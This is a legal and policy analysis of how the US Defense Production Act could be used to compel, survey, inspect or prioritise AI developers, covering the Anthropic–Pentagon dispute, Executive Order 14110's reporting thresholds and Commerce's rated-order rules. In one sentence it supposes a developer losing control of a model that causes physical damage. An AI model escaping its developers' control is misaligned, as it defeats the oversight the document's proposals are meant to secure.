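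The government could draw two further replies from Kavanaugh's dissent. He rejected the argument from disuse because an emergency law is not "a use-it-or-lose-it source of emergency authority". He also argued that Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion over national security, so courts should not demand unusual clarity in such cases. But he stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America, whereas an order to an American developer would apply to a domestic company. The Harvard Law Review's *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026) describes recent presidents increasingly using national security to justify restructuring the domestic economy. Ward doubts that a court would find it easy to treat a compulsory order against a major American company as a national security matter.

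Given these votes, a developer cannot safely rely on the doctrine alone. Three justices decline to use it, and three more might exempt an order that serves the military. It is also uncertain whether an order to one company would raise a major question. The government would describe the order as a limited change to a single product, while the developer would argue that the same reasoning would let a president make any firm he thought capable of the work redesign its product.

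The developer may get more help from the Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Ward observes that this raises doubts about whether the Commerce Department interpreted the Act correctly in its regulations. Judges must now decide for themselves what "performance" and "allocate" mean. They would still have to respect choices the Act leaves to the president, such as whether a contract would promote the national defense.

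Rozenshtein calls the Act "an explicit economic-direction statute" and accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion, but he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. His closest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of those cases, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Still, the Apple cases suggest that judges may be wary of making a company build something at odds with its own product.

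### Existing and new products

Many disputes would therefore depend on whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wants an existing product on different terms, Rozenshtein thinks it can use the allocation power's language about conditions. If it wants a new product, it faces the ambiguity Baker identified and a Commerce rule that by default lets firms refuse orders for things they do not supply.

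The distinction is hard to apply. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the demand that Anthropic drop its contractual restrictions and thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". He told AP that the government might try to overrule a refusal and that litigation was realistic if neither side gave way. Dodge was more confident that the government would lose, calling such an order "very out of bounds under the text of the law". Bullock's caution seems better founded, because the Act does not define a product or specify when different terms create a new one.

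It is especially hard to say what an AI developer already supplies. A developer may have a finished model, or an earlier version without the safety training, that it has never supplied to anyone. Some developers may also sell custom training, and they would struggle to argue that adapting a model is a service they do not perform. Too strict a test would also produce absurd results, since it would let a defense contractor refuse any order that changed a design. A court would more likely ask how much new work the order required and whether the firm did that kind of work for other customers.

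On the narrow reading, the government's case is strongest when it seeks priority access to a service the developer already sells, on the usual terms, and nearly as strong when it seeks a larger share of that service. Removing contractual restrictions is harder to classify, because the model stays the same but the terms of sale change. An order to retrain a model would be weaker still, unless the developer already offered that kind of work. An order to build a new model for a purpose the developer has never served would be weakest, because it would have to rest almost entirely on the president's finding that the developer could build it.

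## The argument that the Act is the wrong law for governing AI

A lawyer could accept the broad reading of section 101(a) and still think presidents should not use the Act to govern AI. Free-market critics hold this view because they think presidents have turned a wartime supply law into a way of managing the economy. Rozenshtein and others hold it because they think that the hard questions about military AI concern what the armed forces may do with it, and that Congress should answer them.

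### From wartime supply to economic control

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. Examples in the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a 2025 report that supports renewing the law, include materials for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1974, $30 million for Navy biofuels under President Obama, fire hoses for California and, in 2022, solar panels. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported on the administration's plan to spend money under the Act to raise gasoline and diesel output.

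*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, applies this critique to AI in detail. Mehra, then a Yale law student, thinks three earlier uses of the Act went too far: Trump's order to keep meatpacking plants open, Biden's funding of plans for future pandemics, and Biden's effort to speed up infant formula production. She argues that meat and formula had substitutes, so the shortages did not threaten national defense. She accepts the use of the Act for COVID-19 vaccines because they had no substitute.

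She thinks Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their training and safety tests strayed further. The order cited fraud, discrimination and lost jobs among its reasons, and she sees the reports as groundwork for future regulation rather than a way to supply the military. She also points out that AI was not in short supply.

Mehra presents these as legal limits, but they work better as advice on when to use an emergency power. The Act contains no test about substitutes, and Congress has widened its definition of national defense several times. Her point about supply is stronger for access to models than for the chips that run them, which developers compete to get.

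Mehra would still let presidents use the Act on AI if an order had a concrete connection to national defense, addressed a specific and identifiable threat, and imposed measures tied to tangible defense needs. She takes the first test from a 1996 appeals court decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which required a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the law behind it. Her examples of acceptable measures include funding autonomous weapons, protecting the supply of chips for defense, and requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on military networks or critical infrastructure. The last example is surprising because an order to train a model would intrude much more on a developer than an order to file a report, and Mehra does not identify which power in the Act would support it.

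Her second test also depends on how capable AI is. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* dismissed the dangers that prompted Biden's order partly because a $5 million prize for an AI that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still unclaimed. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. A threat that looked speculative to these critics might now be specific enough to pass Mehra's test.

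Other free-market groups focus on who should hold the power. In its *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation says that the Act lets the government promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies", and that broad oversight of AI would need legislation. In the later *Trump's Executive Order Marks a Key Step*, the foundation proposes a tighter definition of national defense, declarations under the Act that expire unless Congress renews them, and regular reviews by Congress and inspectors general. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), also for Cato, makes a similar complaint about presidential emergency powers in general.

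### How Republicans changed position

Prominent Republicans had distrusted the Act for decades. Baker recalls that when President George H.W. Bush signed the Act's renewal in 1992, he warned that using its survey power in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. In 2001 Senator Phil Gramm called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Senator John McCain described the Navy's biofuel program as an "alarming departure" from the Act's traditional use.

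Biden's AI order drew the same kind of criticism. In March 2024 Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Republican chairing the House's first hearing on the Act in over a decade, entered the Americans for Prosperity letter into the record. Trump promised to repeal the order and did so in January 2025. In March 2025 he withdrew Biden's findings that green energy products were essential to national defense, and the White House called Biden's use of the Act for those products an abuse of power.

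Eleven months later, Trump's defense secretary, Hegseth, threatened to use Title I against Anthropic. Rozenshtein calls this "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting requirements that Republicans had called "overreach".

A Republican could defend both positions by saying that Biden used a defense law to regulate civilian technology, while Hegseth wanted a product for the military. That distinction addresses the complaint that presidents use the Act for things unrelated to defense, and Hegseth's demand would probably satisfy Mehra's first test. The complaint that presidents are making decisions that belong to Congress still applies to both Biden's use of the Act and Hegseth's demand.

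The Cato Institute's *Expert Available* (2026) called the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic an overstep by the executive branch. Jennifer Huddleston, Cato's senior fellow in technology policy, warned that blacklisting the company would show other developers how far the government would go to control their products, and that foreign governments might copy the tactic.

### Leaving the rules to Congress

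Four days before Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that neither side should set the rules. He accepts that a company may choose its customers and terms, but he also thinks elected governments must control how the military uses its tools. He notes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. In principle, the two claims are easy to reconcile, because Anthropic can keep its restrictions and the Pentagon can find another supplier. He writes that "Neither side gets to conscript the other", which as a matter of policy would rule out a compelled contract.

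He thinks this arrangement is not enough, because the Pentagon can buy an unrestricted model from another company, and a company's restrictions last only as long as its management supports them. He therefore wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government. He would add reporting requirements so that the public can see how the military uses AI.

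Rozenshtein tests his argument by imagining a different president in 2029 who wants to stop using xAI's models because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Someone who sympathizes with Anthropic's restrictions might object to xAI's, so Rozenshtein thinks the rule should not depend on which company or administration is involved.

The Pentagon also appealed to Congress's authority. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare. But Congress has passed very little on the subject. Rozenshtein observes that surveillance law predates AI that can monitor millions of people at once, so a promise to use a model only for lawful purposes rules out less than it seems to. Michael would treat these gaps in the law as permission, but Rozenshtein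 wants Congress to fill them.

After Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein added that it would never have arisen if Congress had already set guidelines on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That is too optimistic, because Congress might have allowed uses that Anthropic opposed, and the company might still have refused to support them. The Pentagon would still have had to choose between finding another supplier and compelling Anthropic, although Congress would at least have approved the use.

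Others agree that Congress should act but differ on how. Castro (2026), a vice president of a technology policy think tank, calls for lawmakers to intervene in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress would then decide on particular deployments without having to write rules for every use in advance. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) surveys several bills on military AI that members had introduced by mid-2026.

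Mehra doubted that Congress would do much. When she wrote, members had introduced more than 120 AI bills, but Congress had enacted only a handful, mostly to promote research. She also expected that legislators with little technical knowledge would leave the difficult decisions to agencies, which might then depend on the largest AI companies for advice. This is a reasonable worry about legislation in general, but it isn't a reason to prefer the Act, which also leaves those decisions to the executive branch, with even less guidance from Congress.

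### Proposals to adapt the Act

Baker writes that AI development needs hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity. Because the Act can help the government obtain most of these, he wanted officials to use it more and Congress to settle its ambiguities before a crisis.

Some of his proposals would use Title III funding. The government could pay for chip factories in the United States and guarantee purchases of the machines that print the finest circuits. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes these machines. The government could also guarantee a market for specialized labeled datasets that intelligence agencies and the military need to train their systems.

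He suggests that the government could use Title I to secure general-purpose chips and get priority access to cloud computing during a crisis. It could use the separate energy power to direct electricity to data centers. He also suggests using Title I to support university programs that train AI specialists, though he doesn't explain how a priority order would do that.

Baker thinks the information power in Title VII could be as important for AI as Title I. The Commerce Department had published no assessment of the American AI industry since 1994, and he thinks regular surveys could help officials predict major advances. He points to two ways of bringing experts into government, a power to employ them without pay and a dormant reserve of private-sector executives. The Act's special hiring power capped pay at about $207,000, while a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at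 a leading technology firm.

He also lists twelve issues for policymakers to address. Besides the ambiguities over new products, allocation and liability, he wants clearer rules on whether the government can give priority to work at universities, what it can pay in an emergency, and whether an order under the Act overrides health and safety laws. He would require prompt public reporting when a president uses the Act in an emergency, and he recommends that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advise on the scope of the allocation power.

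Joel Dodge, the Vanderbilt lawyer who thought Hegseth's proposed order would be unlawful, proposed in 2024 that the executive branch use the Act to acquire chips and other hardware for a public cloud, according to Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* page. The two positions are compatible because buying computing equipment does not require the government to override a developer's judgment about its own model.

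The Hudson Institute makes no proposal specific to AI. Its report recommends six reforms, several of which would affect AI indirectly:

- Congress would tighten the definition of national defense and require each use of the Act to match a published plan for an industry or a verified military need. It would keep "narrow, clearly defined emergency flexibility".
- Agencies would make more use of purchases and purchase commitments, which give a manufacturer a guaranteed buyer. A snapshot of funding in fiscal year 2025 found 28 grants and no other kind of Title III support.
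- The Defense Department would coordinate its overlapping investment programs through plans for particular industries, including microelectronics.
- A public dashboard would show what the money produced, and the department would review what earlier spending achieved.
- Agencies would set deadlines for decisions and send contracting specialists where they were needed. In the same snapshot, they had committed only about 18% of $2 billion.
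- A board that might be led by the Defense Department and the White House budget office would take over the coordinating role that FEMA now holds.

Under Hudson's test, a project must expand capacity the armed forces need or protect something whose loss would weaken them. A chip factory could easily pass, but a rule about how a commercial chatbot treats its users almost certainly would not, so Hudson is closer to Mehra than to Baker on such rules. Cecire also thinks Congress should clarify whether the Act is for emergencies or routine use, but suggests a more permanent executive branch organization to run it.

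### If an emergency comes before a new law

Mehra would let a president respond to an AI-driven attack on the power grid, because the threat would be specific and clearly connected to national defense. She also reads the Act's emergency preparedness clause as covering accidents with tangible effects, so it might apply if a developer lost control of a model that then caused physical damage. Her position is less clear for cases where tests suggest that a model is dangerous but nothing has happened yet. Her objection to acting on speculative risks counts against intervention at that stage, although a warning from tests could be very specific.

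Among other free-market critics, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation accepts that some crises require swift action. Its proposal for automatic expiry implies that the president would act first and Congress would then decide whether to continue. The R Street Institute's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* also recognizes that the law has practical uses in disasters. But in the institute's *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab*, Eli Lehrer prefers special legislation for each emergency and argues that Trump could have asked Congress to approve his ventilator orders in its COVID-19 relief bills. Congress passed relief within weeks in 2020, but an AI-driven cyberattack could do most of its damage in less time.

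Rozenshtein's two essays do not discuss a sudden emergency. He considers the government's power to have its orders filled first well established, which suggests that he would accept priority access to a model, but he does not say whether a president should go further while waiting for Congress. O'Keefe's proposal for prior approval would need an exception for attacks that come before Congress can vote. Otherwise, the government might be unable to use its best defensive systems.

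Baker would reserve the Act's allocation power for emergencies such as a war, or a breakthrough that gave another country a decisive advantage in AI. He would apply it to electricity, cloud storage and computing capacity. Even then, he prefers consultation with industry where it works.

Hudson does not define its emergency exception, but it suggests that for a crisis in a particular industry, the government could set up a temporary board to make decisions. Its example is the board for Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program, which the secretaries of health and defense led together. A board for AI might include the secretaries of defense and commerce, though Hudson does not discuss one.

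Baker, Mehra and Hudson mostly imagine the government needing more from American industry. Neither they nor Rozenshtein considers whether a president should use the Act to make an American developer stop training or withdraw a dangerous model.

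## Demands for information under Title VII

Of the five kinds of demand the government might make on an AI developer, a demand for information has the firmest basis in the Act. The government has made one before, in January 2024, when the Commerce Department sent AI companies a compulsory survey about their most powerful models. In an emergency, officials would probably want more than a survey could provide, such as test results within a day, entry to a data center, or the model itself.

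### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the government demand information from "any person", including a developer, its cloud provider, an outside testing firm or a single engineer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these inquiries, reads the section just as broadly. Under its survey rule, published in the Federal Register (2015), a university, a charity or a supplier several transactions removed from the product under study may have to answer.

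The president can demand reports, inspections and sworn testimony, and require people to keep records, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" allow the Bureau of Industry and Security to send out a compulsory questionnaire.

The President may demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of how well the US industrial base can support the national defense. Before an agency requests information, an authorized official must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The bureau reads this last condition narrowly and will ask a company for data that another agency has but has not made available to the bureau.

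A company cannot use a nondisclosure agreement as a reason to refuse, even though AI developers' contracts with cloud providers, customers and outside testers may restrict what they can reveal. The bureau may excuse a company that is less than a year old, or one for which answering would be impractical. It seldom extends a deadline by more than two weeks, and the original deadline still applies while it considers a request.

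If a company doesn't answer, the bureau can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal district court to enforce it. The court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same maximums as for disobeying a Title I order. A pending bill would raise the Act's fines, but contempt and the risk of prison for individuals probably matter more to a large developer.

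Officials who willfully leak the answers face the same criminal penalties. The government must keep information confidential if the president considers it confidential or the supplier asks, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. The bureau treats every survey response as confidential, but the statute does not specify whether one agency may show a response to another. It once expressly barred sharing some old price-control records with "another Federal agency", but Congress repealed that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text has no such bar. The Pentagon might therefore see what a developer tells Commerce.

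The Act is unclear about when this power ends. Section 705 gives it to the president while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter", but the Act's general expiry clause, now set for 11 December 2026, also covers section 705. The government could argue that the two-year phrase would be pointless if the power expired with the Act. A company could answer that an expired section cannot extend itself. Either way, section 706 preserves prosecutions and lawsuits over earlier violations, so a company could not safely ignore a subpoena and wait for the Act to lapse.

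### Executive Order 14110 and its thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from owners of large computing clusters and developers of "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order used that term for general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

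Developers had to describe their training activities and plans, including how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers search for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this meant any tests the company had run on whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help people obtain biological weapons. Cluster owners had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power each contained.

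The order set provisional thresholds for both groups. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers used widely at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The cluster threshold therefore works out at

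10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

With a chip two and a half times as fast, 40,000 would be enough. The number of chips also depends on numerical precision, which the order did not specify. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would reach the threshold at that precision.

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another. If 100,000 H100s achieved 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and would reach the model threshold in

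10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

They would reach the lower threshold for biological models in about 42 minutes. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would be too small to report, but it could train a reportable model in about 116 days, so renting a smaller cluster would not have spared a developer from reporting.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The bureau sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials may therefore have struggled to compare developers' results. The confidentiality rule has kept the survey answers from the public.

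In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the survey with permanent reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the bureau each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

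The draft would also have raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so linked buildings could count as one cluster. It excluded the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but it still did not specify the kind of arithmetic. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

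Besides training, weights and red-team results, the bureau's draft would require companies to provide "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. The draft attributed this added category to Biden's order, but section 4.2 of the order does not contain it. Section 705 is probably broad enough to support the addition anyway, as long as each question serves a purpose under the Act.

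At the time, the bureau thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that hardly any model in use had needed 10²⁶ operations. More companies would probably qualify now. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. In a July 2026 copy of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the bureau's survey rules end just before where the AI section would have gone.

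The revocation ended the program but not the power to demand information. Commerce sent its 2024 survey under its ordinary rules, months before it proposed any regulation specific to AI, and it could send another under those same rules.

### Whether the reports served the Act's purposes

Mehra bases her objection that the reports had no link to production partly on the wording of section 705, which ties the president's discretion to enforcing or administering the Act. She adds that Biden's order sought "abstract knowledge" about models, whereas presidents had previously used the Act to deal with shortages and production capacity.

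The best reply is the sentence on industry studies that Congress added in 2003. Mehra quotes it but bases her argument on the older language about enforcement and administration. A study of what the industrial base can do gathers information and does not require a shortage. Officials may need to study an industry because they do not know whether a shortage is coming.

Commerce relied on that sentence in its draft rule and gave four reasons why the defense industry needed the information. Makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government had to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether to encourage more development. It also had to know whether those models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone. It had to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it had to prepare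 the defense industry for adversaries who might use AI to build weapons.

The first three reasons are concerns a large customer would raise with an important supplier, and they fit the Act well. The fourth fits less well, because a model's ability to help a terrorist does not measure what American industry can produce. Commerce connected the two by arguing that the results would show whether to invest in defenses. The White House also undermined the industrial rationale. Its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, told Boak that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", which is the aim of a safety regulator. However, the order only required reports and did not make a release depend on their contents.

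Mehra also suggests that compliance could cost enough to raise a major question. Commerce estimated that its rule would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million, a tiny sum for companies that build clusters of 100,000 chips. Mehra worries more about delays to new products, but a duty to notify the government would not by itself make a company wait. She accepts that courts might uphold a narrower order requiring developers to disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries could exploit.

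No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order. Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but he warns that this does not make every demand lawful. Although the episode is good evidence of what the government can ask for, it is weak evidence of what the government can compel under Title I.

### How the AI survey compares with others

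Commerce has run compulsory industry surveys under the Act since the mid-1980s. A 2025 Federal Register notice lists their usual subjects, including employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires companies that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States to take part in a study of their industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. On a survey page, the bureau makes similar demands of companies in the drug-ingredient supply chain. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce began surveying about 500 manufacturers on what slows the military's adoption of 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

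The closest precedent for the AI survey is from 2011, when Commerce required telecommunications companies to disclose the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks. Officials were worried about Chinese spying. Commerce's questions, like those about AI, were more about the technology's security than about output. Commerce had therefore used section 705 to investigate security risks more than a decade before Biden's order.

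One member of the public who commented on the bureau's 2015 survey rule remembered the episode as more coercive, and believed that the government had "seized equipment from telecommunications companies" under the Act in 2011. The bureau replied in the Federal Register that it does not seize property under the Act in connection with criminal charges, and that the rule did not mention any power to do so.

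The AI program differed from the usual surveys in two ways that help its critics. First, the 2015 rule describes surveys as "one-time exercises", while the proposed AI reports would have continued every quarter. Section 705 lets the president require reports by regulation, so regular reporting is lawful in principle, but it is harder to call a study. Second, the AI answers could have affected a company's business. The Bureau of Industry and Security assures drug-ingredient companies that their individual answers will not affect whether they get government funding, but Commerce planned to use the AI reports to decide which models were secure enough for defense products.

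### Urgent demands and inspections

Suppose an AI model is helping attackers break into hospital networks, and the government wants its developer's cybersecurity test results within 24 hours. Neither section 705 nor the bureau's rules set a minimum time to respond. Under the rules, a subpoena is the next step after a company ignores a request, so Commerce might have to send a request first. The statute does not require this sequence.

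Officials would still have to define the purpose of the demand. They could tie it to a decision under the Act, such as whether to give hospitals priority access to a defensive model. If they mainly wanted to find out who was to blame for the attack, the demand's connection to the Act would be much weaker, and an ordinary criminal investigation would be a better tool.

A developer that willfully refused would commit a crime, but only a court could make it hand over the results. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* in 1950, judges have generally enforced agency demands that are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry, though they also consider the burden of complying. A court would probably uphold a one-day deadline for finished test results, which are files that a company can send within an hour, but probably not a demand for every record about the model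 by the next morning.

The government might also want to inspect a data center, perhaps to check whether a company is training a model it did not report. Section 705 expressly covers "premises or property". Inspectors could count the chips, examine the network and read the operating logs. If the developer rents the building or the machines, inspectors could also approach the owner.

Forcing entry would be harder, because the subpoena clause lets a court order testimony and documents but does not mention inspections. The government would have to rely on section 706, which allows an injunction to enforce any provision of the Act, and would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant or its equivalent when a business refused them entry, even though a statute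 authorized their inspections. Courts make exceptions for closely regulated industries and for urgent danger. AI development is not clearly a closely regulated industry, so without an immediate threat the government would need a judge's approval.

### An order to run new tests

Existing test results may not cover what the government needs to know. A developer might have tested whether its model can find flaws in office software but never tried it on hospital equipment. Biden's order required companies to report red-team results but did not require them to run any particular test.

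The government could argue that section 705 lets it "obtain such information" as it needs, and that testing an AI model is sometimes the only way to obtain it. Companies already compile figures, write explanations and even make forecasts in response to surveys, so the power cannot be limited to documents that exist when the request arrives.

But carrying out a research project is different from working out an answer. A serious test of a model can occupy specialists and expensive chips for weeks. Section 705 provides no payment beyond standard witness fees, which suggests that Congress did not expect it to require that much work. A court might let the government require a developer to put a short list of questions to its own model and report the answers. A paid contract under Title I would be a sounder basis for a long series of experiments. The government could also do the testing itself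 if it had access to the model.

### Whether weights are information

The most aggressive use of section 705 would be a subpoena for a model's weights. The government could argue that "information" is a broad word that literally covers weights, since they are numbers in a file. It could add that if a company must hand over a spreadsheet, it must also hand over a much larger table of numbers.

The rest of section 705 makes it hard to read the provision as covering model weights. The section covers information that helps the president administer the Act or study an industry. People can learn very little about a model by reading its billions of weights. They learn about it by running it, and the government could watch the developer do that without taking a copy. A subpoena for the weights would therefore cover much more than the inquiry needed.

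The section also lets a company keep its original records where it usually stores them if it gives the government a certified copy. This protects a business with paper accounts, because officials get the information they want and the business carries on as before. But a copy of a model's weights is as useful as the original, and would let the government run and alter the model without the developer. The confidentiality rule would not prevent this, since it forbids publication and disclosure but does not mention use.

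Under both Biden's order and the draft rule, companies had to identify who held model weights and describe how they protected them, but did not have to hand over the weights themselves. The government probably could not get a copy through section 705, and if it did, it would have a weak claim to use the model for anything beyond the inquiry. Other ways it might obtain the weights depend on different powers.

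### Where finding out becomes control

Section 705 lets the government find out what a developer is doing, but not direct the developer's work. The government could require a company to give six months' notice of a large training run, but nothing in section 705 supports making the company wait for official approval before starting the run, which would amount to a licensing system.

Some orders would be harder to classify under Title VII. The power to require "the keeping of such records" could support an order to save the logs of a training run, and perhaps an order not to delete a model that had malfunctioned. If the government ordered a company to leave a running system untouched so that inspectors could study it, the company might have to stop using the machines for anything else. The order would then effectively pause the company's other work on those machines, and a court should ask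 whether saving a copy of the system would preserve the same evidence.

Permanent inspectors could lawfully watch a training run and report what they saw, but section 705 would not authorize them to halt it. If they found something alarming, the government would have to persuade the developer to stop, or find authority for an order in Title I or another law.

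## Priority orders for computing power and model access

In an emergency, the government may want to use a developer's model or a cloud provider's chips ahead of everyone else, and the priority power in section 101(a) is meant for this. For chips, data centers and AI models, officials use that power through the Commerce Department's rules on rated orders (15 CFR part 700). Commerce wrote the rules with factories in mind, but they cover services as well as goods.

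### What makes an order binding

The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) sets two priority levels, DO and DX. A firm must put a DO order ahead of unrated orders if it cannot otherwise deliver on time, and a DX order ahead of both DO and unrated orders. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the firm first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. Baker explains that the Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent needs and that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve it. Most orders for computing power would therefore probably carry a DO rating.

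A valid rated order has four parts: a rating with a code for the program it supports, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense and that the supplier must follow the regulation. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates, so a demand for every spare chip right away is not a valid rated order. Many cloud and AI contracts let customers use a service as needed. If such a contract has no delivery dates, the government must send dated purchase orders under it, and each order has priority only from the day the supplier receives it.

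The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give written reasons for a rejection. In an emergency, the order can shorten the deadline to 6 hours if a hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

Commerce has authorized four agencies to rate orders: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. A private company can ask for the same authority. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Priorities Assistance* (2026), an electric utility that needed chips to defend its network would ask FEMA to determine in writing that its program promotes the national defense, and would ask Commerce for permission to use a rating.

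An agency that already buys computing time or model access has the easier option of adding a rating to its existing contract. The supplier must give that contract preference from the day it receives the change. This avoids any argument about whether the Act lets the government force a new contract on an unwilling seller. But an amendment that significantly alters the supplier's schedule counts as a new rated order, which the supplier must accept or reject under the usual rules.

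### Passing the rating to suppliers

A firm that needs supplies to fill a rated order must generally place rated orders for them, using its customer's rating. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* (2026) gives the example of a company that receives a DO-A3 order for a navigation system and must use the same rating to buy semiconductors for it. The duty continues down the supply chain. If a developer needed to rent more chips to fill a rated order for access to its model, it would place a rated order with its cloud provider. The provider might then have to take chips away from a competing developer.

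This duty has important gaps for data centers. A firm must ask for special authority to use its customer's rating to buy production equipment, or computers "when not used as production items", which probably describes the chips that a cloud provider installs in its own buildings. Commerce's rules also do not apply to electricity or to communications services covered by a separate executive order. The government could therefore secure chips for a defensive AI system and still need a separate order for the electricity to run them.

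### When a firm may refuse

A firm must accept every rated order unless the regulation provides an exception. If it cannot fill an order by the required date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not reject a rated order because of a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work, but it must refuse a delivery date that would interfere with an order of equal or higher rank it has already accepted. For a DO order, that means any earlier rated order; for a DX order, it means only an earlier DX order.

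Section 700.13(c) lists five cases in which a firm may choose to refuse, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the firm's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
- The firm produces, acquires or provides the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater.
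- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. A firm cannot use this ground against the US government.
- Accepting or performing the order would violate another Commerce regulation, order or official action under the Act or related laws.

All five grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so a Pentagon contracting officer would need Commerce to step in to override a refusal based on them. Even then, the firm could argue in court that the Act itself does not authorize the demand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026) records a change to part 700 in July 2026, so a firm should check the current wording before relying on any of these grounds.

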